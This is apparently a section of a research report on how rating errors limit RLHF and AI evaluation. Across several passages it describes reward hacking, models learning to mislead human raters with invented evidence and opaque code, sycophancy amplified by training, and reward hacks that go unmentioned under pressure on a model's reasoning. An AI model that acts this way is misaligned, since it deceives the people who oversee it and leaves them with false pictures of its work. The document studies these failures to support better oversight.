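### When more selection lowers quality

Quality does not always keep rising with more selection. Suppose ratings are accurate except that one output in 1,000 gets an undeserved bonus of 100 points, for example because it contains a strange phrase that the reward model scores too highly. Quality still has a variance of 1, so any output with the bonus is rated above every output without it.

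| Outputs to choose from | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 |

With 100 outputs to choose from, usually none has the bonus, and selection works well. With 1,000, usually one does, and it wins whatever its quality. With 10,000, about ten do, so the developer gets the best of those ten.

Over-optimization is a fall in true quality as selection or training gets stronger. The standard study of it is a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, which let them measure "true" quality cheaply, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized against the smaller models, true quality eventually fell. Because the large model defined true quality, the study shows the effects that imperfectly imitating a judge can have, but it doesn't measure how large human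 judges' errors are.

### Heavy-tailed error

Developers rely on the penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent over-optimization. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $Q(y)$ is the chance the starting model writes answer $y$, and $P(y)$ is the chance the trained policy does. If the starting model writes each of two answers half the time, and the trained policy writes one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats.

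Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough. Formally, a quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$e^{tx}\,P(X>x)\to\infty \text{ as } x\to\infty, \text{ for every } t>0$$

For example, suppose the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$. With $t$ at 0.1, the product of $e^{tx}$ and this chance is 0.02 when $x$ is 100, 61 when it is 200 and about 400,000 when it is 300. For a normal distribution, the product instead falls toward zero as $x$ grows.

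If rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a very high average reward with almost no drift by writing the most overrated answers slightly more often. Suppose the starting model's rewards follow the $1/x^3$ rule, and the policy writes answers with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases. Its average reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. If it instead writes answers with rewards above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. With a normal distribution with a variance of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

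If a policy gets its extreme rewards from errors and gives nearly all the same answers as the starting model, it is no better than that model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They find the same problem when a developer accepts only outputs rated above a threshold. If error is heavy-tailed and unrelated to quality, and extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back down to that of an unselected output.

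If quality and error are both light-tailed and unrelated, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises quality without limit, as in the first table.

The theorem about drift shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both reward and drift, which may still improve quality. A developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but the cap hides real differences between outputs that would score above it.

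The rewards in Kwa and colleagues' tests did not appear to be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used a public reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama model, and the rewards looked roughly bell-shaped. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards, but the best one scored only 1.9 points above average. The Llama model was very unlikely to write that text. Making it do so 1% of the time would raise the average reward by 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the model's original behavior. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both reward models in the study are small by current standards.

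### Over-optimization without extreme errors

If rewards are light-tailed, something else must explain the 2022 result. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are related in practice, whereas their reassuring theorem assumes they are independent.

This can happen even when errors don't favor bad outputs. In an example from the paper, quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Raters make random errors with a variance of 4 on outputs with a quality between −1 and 1, and score all others perfectly. Errors average zero at every level of quality, yet outputs that score 2 have an average quality of about 0.9, while those that score 6 have an average quality of about 0.4. Outputs with a quality of 6 are so rare that nearly every score of 6 comes from a large positive error on an ordinary output.

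As selection increases indefinitely, average quality approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because an output near the top of the noisy range needs a slightly smaller upward rating error to reach a very high score. Their main point still holds, since perfect ratings would have let quality rise without limit.

A developer who checked these ratings for bias at each level of quality would find none, but unequal reliability would still make the highest score a bad basis for choosing.

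### Error rates that change during training

Training can also spoil a correction that was accurate when the developer estimated it. In the running example of a checked subset, 55% of answers are correct, and raters approve 95% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Suppose training leaves the share of correct answers at 55% but makes the wrong ones more convincing, so that raters now approve 60% of them. Total approval rises from 70% to 79%. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives

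$$\frac{0.7925-0.40}{0.95-0.40}\approx 0.71$$

The developer would conclude that the share of correct answers had risen by 16 percentage points, when it had not changed. Regression calibration with the old figures would give 61%, which is closer but still wrong. The developer could not detect the mistake from the ratings alone, because an approval rate of 79% is also possible with the old error rates. The developer needs to check a sample of the trained policy's answers to find the new miss rate. With that rate, 60%, the same formula gives 0.1925/0.35, or 55%.

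Miss rates can rise even if training makes the policy better. In the original example, 45 of 100 answers are wrong, and raters miss the flaws in 18 of them, or 40%. If training fixes 18 of the 27 answers with visible flaws and leaves the hidden flaws alone because raters never penalized them, the share of correct answers rises from 55% to 73%. Raters now miss the flaws in 18 of the 27 remaining wrong answers, or 67%, and the old correction overestimates the share of correct answers at 86%. This happens even though the policy has not learned to hide flaws, because training on ratings removes the flaws that raters can see, and the ones that remain are harder to see on average.

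### An experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether miss rates rise in practice. They trained small language models on two tasks where they knew the right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and tests determined whether the program worked.

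Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions about passages. One was trained on human judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on people's votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

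People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five native English speakers judged the answers to questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs; they had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The tasks used 250 questions and 250 programming problems.

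| | Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Miss rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose although the share of correct outputs barely changed. The paper's main results are increases in the miss rate of 24.1 percentage points in the first column and 18.3 points for programs. In the first column, raters did worse than chance after the increase. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increases.

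The raters were no less careful with the new outputs, spending slightly longer on the new programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Their comments suggest several reasons for the extra mistakes. After training, the model invented more believable evidence, such as statistics that were not in the passage, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and less likely to crash on unusual inputs, and some passed every test a rater wrote.

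Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. The share of correct outputs rose, and miss rates increased much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original experiment's code and argue that the setup did not represent ordinary RLHF. The program that trained the model to answer questions cut each passage down to its opening. By GPT-4o's estimate, the opening was not enough to determine the right answer in 86% to 89% of cases. The reward models never received the passage, so they could not reward an argument for being right, and the policy could improve its reward only by becoming more persuasive.

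Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. With the original code, they reproduced the training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and marked which quotations really came from the passage. After these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward and exceeded 70%.

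When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The policy therefore seems to need the full text to learn the right answers, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or its instructions. Chandna and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two.

They found milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun that experiment or the version of the question task with the other reward model.

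They also did not repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows how often people would approve the repaired model's mistakes. Higher accuracy doesn't answer this question, because raters can miss a larger share of a model's mistakes even as it makes fewer of them.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. Real raters with limited time can't check a long article either, so a reward model that isn't shown the passage simulates their position. Wen and colleagues added that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power. They also said they had never instructed or rewarded a model to deceive people, but accepted that others might distinguish intended from unintended deception differently.

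Both sides are partly right because they describe different situations. Chandna and colleagues are right that a competent developer would let the policy read the passage, and the experiment is poor evidence of how much ordinary training raises miss rates. But a reward that cannot depend on correctness is a reasonable model of ratings for outputs that nobody can check. The experiment remains some of the best evidence for that case, since real people judged the outputs and their miss rates rose sharply. The programming result is harder to interpret because the reward came from simple tests like the ones raters write, so training favored the faulty programs that those raters would miss.

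### How training amplifies agreement

Training can also exaggerate a small, steady bias in the ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens to a preference for agreeing with the user. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and assume that training finds the ideal policy for a given reward and drift penalty. If the starting model agrees with the user in a share $p$ of its answers, training changes that share by

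$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{s\times\text{reward}}$ among answers that agree with the user, and $m_0$ is the average among answers that correct the user. The training strength $s$ equals 1 divided by the weight of the drift penalty. Agreement becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose the reward model scores answers that agree with the user 0.24 higher, the size of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found. If the starting model agrees with 30% of false beliefs, the same bias raises that share to 35% at a training strength of 1, 59% at a strength of 5, and 83% at a strength of 10.

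The effect is small when the starting model already answers correctly almost every time. If it agrees with a false claim only 1% of the time, a strength of 1 raises that share to 1.3%, because training can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes writes.

When raters prefer agreeing answers to corrections most of the time, the reward model does not always give agreeing answers a higher average reward. The average reward depends on the log-odds of the raters' choices, so one decisive loss can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is outrageous and they prefer it only 1% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, for an average of −0.09. The reward model therefore scores the correction slightly higher than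 the average agreeing answer.

With very weak training, this would make agreement slightly less common. But at a training strength of 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%, because training mostly reinforces the nine answers with high rewards and the model stops writing the tenth. A developer who compared average rewards would have wrongly predicted that agreement would fall.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections. For those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common. For the other prompts, it made agreement less common.

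Selection can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on the prompt. The researchers measured no human ratings, so the experiment does not show where the reward models' preferences came from. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the mistaken belief. If so, independent raters would reduce the bias, but the researchers did not test this.

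They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from increasing it:

$$\text{penalty}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example with a reward gap of 0.24, the penalty is also 0.24, and the policy still agrees 30% of the time. For the ten agreeing answers, the penalty is 0.30 at a strength of 1. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. Using it requires a program that detects when an answer endorses a false belief, and they warn that a policy may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

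Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a comparable failure in a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) became 61% less frequent, but signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

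## Outputs that nobody can check

Every correction described so far requires some outputs whose true quality the developer knows. As models improve, that quality becomes harder to determine. First, ordinary ratings lose much of their value as a supplement to careful checks. Then the careful checks begin to contain more mistakes than the outputs do. On the hardest tasks, the developer has no checks and must use error rates measured on easier tasks.

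### Ratings that save fewer checks

In the running example of a checked subset, where 55% of answers are correct, ordinary ratings make 200 random checks as informative as about 310. If the model improves until 95% of its answers are correct and the raters' error rates stay the same, the ratings make 200 checks only as informative as 250. False alarms rise from 9% of the raters' rejections to 61%, so a rejection is much weaker evidence of a flaw.

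Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general limit on this saving. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the ordinary verdicts and the truth, then $n$ checks combined with unlimited ratings are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

checks without ratings. In the original example, $\rho^2$ is 0.36, which gives 200/0.64, or about 310. The limit covers every unbiased method that uses a random checked sample and does not model how errors vary with the prompt. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight already reaches it, so a cleverer formula would not help.

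Their main result concerns raters who are no more accurate than the model. If the raters' verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5. The ratings can then at most double the value of the checks. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and three raters each give the right verdict on 950 of them:

| Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | What 200 checks are worth |
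|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 50 | 380 |
| 25 of 50 | 25 | 258 |
| None | None | 200 |

The rater in the last row agrees with the truth 95% of the time but saves no checks, because they approve everything. Even the rater who catches every wrong answer stays below the limit of 400. The limit rises when raters are more accurate than the model. With a rater who makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, each check could be worth up to eight checks made without the rater.

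Dorner and colleagues also measured how much checking language models save when used as judges. On a multiple-choice test, yes-or-no verdicts from a judge made each check worth less than two checks without one, and often much less, except when leading models judged a much weaker model. On a set of chatbot prompts with expert judgments, the value came close to two for some models but never reached it.

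Using such verdicts without any checks can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models also get those 80 right, but one gets 85 right in total and the other gets 95. The weaker model and the judge are both wrong on 15 questions, so they agree on 95. The stronger model and the judge agree on only 85, so the stronger model appears worse.

The proof uses no facts about language models, and Dorner and colleagues note that it also covers crowdworkers. The experiment by Recchia and colleagues met the proof's condition almost exactly, because the verdicts people gave after doing research were right 74% of the time and GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Using those verdicts could therefore have reduced the number of expert answers needed to measure GPT-4's accuracy by at most half.

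The condition fails when judging is much easier than doing. People can recognize a working program that they could not have written, so their verdicts may be right more often than the model's programs are. The theorem's limit applies to estimates of an average, but a reward model can still learn from flawed ratings which kinds of output tend to be better.

### When the reference is wrong

The theorem assumes that the checks are always right. In practice a check compares an output with a reference, such as an expert's solution, and the expert can be wrong. If the reference is wrong with probability $e_r$ and the model with probability $e_m$, the errors are independent, and each question has two possible answers, then the share of disagreements in which the reference is wrong is

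$$\frac{e_r(1-e_m)}{e_r(1-e_m)+e_m(1-e_r)}$$

If the reference is 95% accurate and the model is 98% accurate, 0.049/(0.049 + 0.019), or 72%, of the model's apparent mistakes are actually mistakes in the reference.

The model would score 93.2% against this reference, and a perfect model would score 95%. A model that copied every mistake in the reference would score 100%, though only 95% of its answers would be right. More checks of the same kind would only make the 93.2% figure more precise.

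A faulty reference also distorts the estimated error rates of good raters. A perfect rater would approve the 72% of "wrong" answers that are really correct, so would appear to have a miss rate of 72%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then lower this rater's accurate estimate of 98% to 93.2%.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found errors in their reference solutions while testing a current model. They had collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighboring fields considerably longer. Each had an answer that was hard to guess, usually a number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 right, though at first it seemed to have missed several of these. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors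 in the experts' own solutions, and every corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Four such errors in the answer key would have lowered Astra's measured accuracy from 98% to 90%.

Rechecking disagreements is an efficient way to repair a reference. In the example with 95% and 98% accuracy, the developer would recheck only 68 of every 1,000 answers and would find nearly all of the reference's mistakes. But because those answers were all marked wrong, rechecking them can only raise the model's score, and it misses any mistake that the model and the reference share. Independent errors would rarely produce the same hard-to-guess number, but some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

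The wording of a question can also be faulty. Chandra and colleagues found two prompts that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and adjusted the answer key to accept the models' choices.

Experts could correct these references because they could redo a calculation when they suspected an error. A thirty-year forecast or a new theory of how AI systems generalize may have no calculation to redo.

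### Borrowing error rates from easier tasks

A developer who cannot check some outputs can measure raters' error rates on tasks with known answers and assume that the same rates, or the same trend, hold for the outputs nobody can check. Suppose raters miss 20% of flaws in work that takes an expert an hour to check, 30% when it takes a day and 40% when it takes a week. The developer extends the trend and guesses 50% for work that nobody can check. If raters approve 85% of that work and their false alarm rate is 5%, the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates that 78% of it is correct. But raters would also approve 85% if they missed 80% of flaws and only 33% of the work were correct.

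In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect a gap of this kind. They discuss plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. They argue that errors in the agents' research would be harder for people to catch than errors in human research, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Their four main reasons are also relevant to whether error rates measured on checkable tasks apply to uncheckable ones.

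The first is the effect of training for approval, which leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Measuring miss rates on the trained model's own outputs accounts for this only if training puts the same pressure on checkable and uncheckable tasks. When answers are checkable, developers can train on correctness, which raised miss rates much less than training on flawed rewards did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. For uncheckable tasks, they can train only on approval, so the miss rate is likely to be higher.

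Agents may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. Reviewers who are used to human errors might not look for this. Strange mistakes can be easy to fix once someone knows about them, and tests on checkable tasks would reveal some of the common ones. Those that occur only on harder tasks would remain unknown.

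Some correct solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. A developer could refuse to accept any such argument, which would risk false alarms (rejecting correct solutions) instead of misses (accepting flawed ones). This is safer, but the developer might reject the only solution that works.

Finally, agents that share training data and internal parameters may repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Human researchers share assumptions too, and a careful reviewer can spot two papers that use the same technique. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping such dependencies with methods from safety engineering, but these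 methods only cover dependencies that somebody has identified.

People who know that AI research contains hidden errors can't tell how much less weight to give it, because that depends on the miss rate, which they don't know. This weakens one possible objection to the whole argument, that such people would give the research less weight and so make slower progress instead of becoming overconfident.

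In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that resembles ordinary science, because people have a fairly good record of evaluating such work. Bowkis and colleagues reply that individual scientific judgments have often been poor, and that repeated testing corrected them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a new theory forced them to give up the idea. Science's error rate after decades of correction is a poor guide to what reviewers will catch before a developer has to decide whether to release a model.

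### Learning to predict the rater

A reward model that fits its ratings perfectly may still have learned the wrong thing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera would show after each possible plan. Some plans leave the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks the same. To predict the picture correctly in both cases, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Its developers therefore train an added component, the reporter, on people's answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

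The reporter could learn to translate what the system has worked out into terms people understand, which would make it what Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a direct translator. It could instead learn to predict what a person would say after watching the video, which would make it a human simulator. The two would give different answers only when the person would be wrong.

Mistakes in the training data favor the human simulator. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong because of a misleading camera view. The direct translator matches 950 of their answers and the simulator matches all 1,000. If each assigns 99% probability to its own answer, the average penalty is 0.24 for the translator and 0.01 for the simulator. Testing on more answers from the same people would give the same result.

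A correction that uses one error rate for all questions does not solve this. If the developer knows that people are wrong 5% of the time and applies forward correction, a reporter that puts all its probability on one answer is treated as giving that answer a 95% probability of being the one recorded. The translator's average penalty is then 0.20 and the simulator's is 0.05, because the simulator also predicts the wrong answers people give. The developer would need to know which questions people get wrong, and that requires the true answers.

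Training only on questions that people reliably get right removes the simulator's advantage but doesn't favor the other reporter. Both reporters match every answer in the data and differ only on questions that people cannot judge, so the developer doesn't know which one training will produce.

Researchers have looked for ways to favor a truthful reporter over a human simulator. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever two situations look alike to a person, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter uses the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary without being any more truthful.

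These worst-case arguments show that a training method could produce a human simulator, not that real training usually does. They still give the developer a reason to look for a measurement that does not come from the same kind of rater.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics and some programming, a computer can check a proof line by line, so people can use the result without following the argument, however long or strange it is. Chandra and colleagues list two famous problems that AI agents have solved, the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and the dying percolation conjecture, and both have formal proofs.

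A proof checker has almost no random error, and confident wording or style does not affect its result. It checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people intended. For example, a developer who wants a program that sorts a list might define success as returning items in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that definition, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. People still have much less to check, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

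*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about formal verification in general. Verification gives strong guarantees where it applies, but people must still understand the tools and specify the task properly. Many tasks, such as giving good medical advice or writing a fair summary, have no complete formal specification.

### Delayed outcomes and planted errors

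Outputs that no rater could judge in advance can sometimes be checked later, by seeing whether a forecast came true or a proposed drug worked. Outcomes have an advantage over ratings because a persuasive output doesn't change them. Errors in judging quality by outcomes are also more likely to be random, since luck can make a good plan fail or a poor one succeed.

Suppose good plans succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 50%. If 62% of a model's plans succeed, the share of good plans is (0.62 − 0.50)/(0.70 − 0.50), or 60%. Because the two success rates are so close, this estimate is typically off by about 8 percentage points even with 1,000 plans. The developer also has to know the two success rates, and the model may be out of date by the time the outcomes arrive.

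Bowkis and colleagues propose giving a model problems that scientists solved after its training data ends, so that evaluators don't have to wait to learn the true answer. They offer this as a direction for future work and report no results. The method would also cover only questions that people have answered, which may be easier than those they have not.

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, argues that alignment research may lack tasks with safe feedback. A developer can train a new model and see whether it writes better code, but cannot safely give a model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would.

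To estimate immediately how many errors reviewers miss, a developer can plant known errors in work it believes to be sound and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, along with 24 that were already there. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were 30 original errors and 6 remain. If the original errors are harder to find and reviewers catch only 30% of them, there were 80 and 56 remain.

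The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble natural ones. People can plant only mistakes they can think of, which probably makes the remaining errors seem rarer than they are. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which an AI agent hides errors in a collection of research papers and a second team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. The agent might invent subtler flaws than a person would, which would make the estimate more cautious, but the experiment still could not show that natural errors are no harder to find than planted ones.

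### Debate and critique

In another approach, AI models look for flaws and people judge only the points in dispute. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The method depends on false arguments being easier to expose than to defend, and on the judge being able to tell when a model has exposed one.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer, and with letting the judge answer alone. The comparison covered nine kinds of task, with 128 questions each. Language models played every role, and weaker models usually stood in for human judges.

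Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with judges who answered alone, debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, but it did no better than showing the judge the article. When the judge had all the information but was less skilled than the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all. This last result matters most for outputs that nobody can check, because the obstacle there is often a lack of skill rather than a missing document.

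The experiment also showed a risk in relying on one adviser. When the adviser chose which answer to defend, judges were equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second model argued against that choice, judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. The study gives only a rough idea of how well debate would work now, because the models are old and had no training in debate, and none of the judges were people.

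Debate does not remove systematic human error, because people still have to answer the smaller questions that decide the dispute. One way to allow for this error is to assume that people answer at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, without assuming which ones. Suppose Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues against it. Before they start, Bob writes a rule that selects at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions, and he may replace the human answer to any of those with any other answer. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that holds under any set of human errors up to that size.

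With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, an argument that depends on a single human answer would fail, because Bob could overrule that answer. Alice would need several separate lines of support, so that no small group of errors could invalidate all of them.

The weakness is in the words "all questions". If people can be wrong about 1% of a million everyday questions, Bob may overrule 10,000 answers. A debate about an advanced scientific claim might involve only 100 questions, all of them unusual, and Bob could overrule every one, so Alice would lose even when she was right. People could also actually be wrong about all 100 while being right about 99% of everyday questions. Measuring errors on the questions that come up in debates avoids this problem, but the developer would have to know how often people get those questions wrong. Experts with more time can estimate that for some of the questions, but $\varepsilon$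 remains an assumption for the rest.

Marro and colleagues use critique to rank models without an answer key. An answer counts as correct if no other model can show a specific error in it, such as a counterexample or an invalid step. The researchers had eight language models each write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, producing 352 questions. To remove faulty questions, they dropped any for which the answer given by the model that wrote it did not survive criticism. The other models then answered the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question could either accept an answer or point out an error. Model judges decided the disputes, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided those on which the judges were not unanimous. The human work took about 90 hours.

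The resulting ranking broadly matched the models' results in three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. Replacing the human verdicts with those of any single model, even the much weaker GPT-3.5, barely changed the ranking. This supports the claim that judging a specific error is easier than solving the problem. But the competitions have known answers, and the tests used models from 2025 or earlier on mathematics that experts could still judge.

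Marro and colleagues state that the method can prove an answer wrong, by verifying an error in it, but cannot prove an answer right, because the critics may have missed an error. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader describes the same problem with AI reviewers. A person can usually confirm a model's statement that a paper is missing something specific, but nobody can confirm its statement that nothing is missing.

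The study does contain some evidence about missed errors. Among 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question in which critics had refuted neither answer, 4.23% contradicted each other. As with disagreements between raters, the average error rate among the paired answers must be at least half that figure, or about 2.1%. Contradictions were common in pairs that included GPT-3.5 (14% to 18%) and rare between the leading models (0% to 0.4%). Marro and colleagues therefore suggest that critique misses fewer errors as models improve. That may be right, but the leading models would also rarely contradict one another if they made the same mistakes.

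### Training on easier or weaker labels

A developer can train a model on tasks with reliable labels and hope that what it learns carries over to hard tasks. This avoids having to measure quality on the hard tasks, but it assumes that the model learns to do good work, not just to pass the checks used in training. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer can't test this assumption directly, because the test would require the missing labels. They suggest practicing on tasks that only experts can judge. Non-experts supply the training signal, and the experts' judgments show how well the training worked.

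Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) ran experiments of this type in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They had small language models write flawed example answers to math problems, database queries and general instructions, then trained larger models to imitate them. In all four combinations of models and tasks, the larger model did better than the small one it imitated. But it also copied some of the small model's mistakes and fell well short of the same model trained on correct examples. The larger model's behavior was therefore between that of the direct translator and the human simulator.

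Ye and colleagues then took the usual next step of having the small models choose between pairs of the larger model's answers. They trained the larger model on those choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Performance barely changed and sometimes fell. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, training exploited errors in the choices, and when it was strong, the model could not change enough to unlearn the mistakes it had copied. The same method worked when the researchers replaced the flawed choices with correct ones.

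The researchers got better results by using the flawed choices to repair the examples. They split the examples in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model write new answers for the half it had not seen. The rater compared each new answer with the existing example, and the preferred one stayed in the training data. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the improved examples and repeated the process.

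This can work even with an unreliable rater. Suppose 400 of 1,000 examples are right, and 550 of the new answers are. If a new answer is equally likely to be right whether or not the original was, 330 new answers would fix a wrong example and 180 would replace a right one with a wrong one. A rater who picks the right answer 70% of the time would accept 231 of the fixes and 54 of the harmful replacements, which raises the number of correct examples from 400 to 577. The rater's mistakes stay in the data, but training on that data doesn't push the model toward those mistakes, whereas training it to maximize a reward does.

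Ye and colleagues also tried the method with crowdworkers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. Over two rounds, repairing the examples improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did, as judged by GPT-4o.

The experiment is encouraging but provides little evidence about raters who lack the necessary skill. The researchers limited people's time on ordinary tasks, and the results looked most like the simulations in which the comparisons were reliable. A large language model may also imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, because it was trained on so much human writing. If so, experiments that use small models as teachers would underestimate how much of a human rater's error a model copies.

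In the second round, workers chose the model's answers over the human ones less often. The model may have stopped producing better answers, or its answers may have become too complex for workers to judge in the time they had. Ye and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and the workers' choices alone are not enough to tell which is right.
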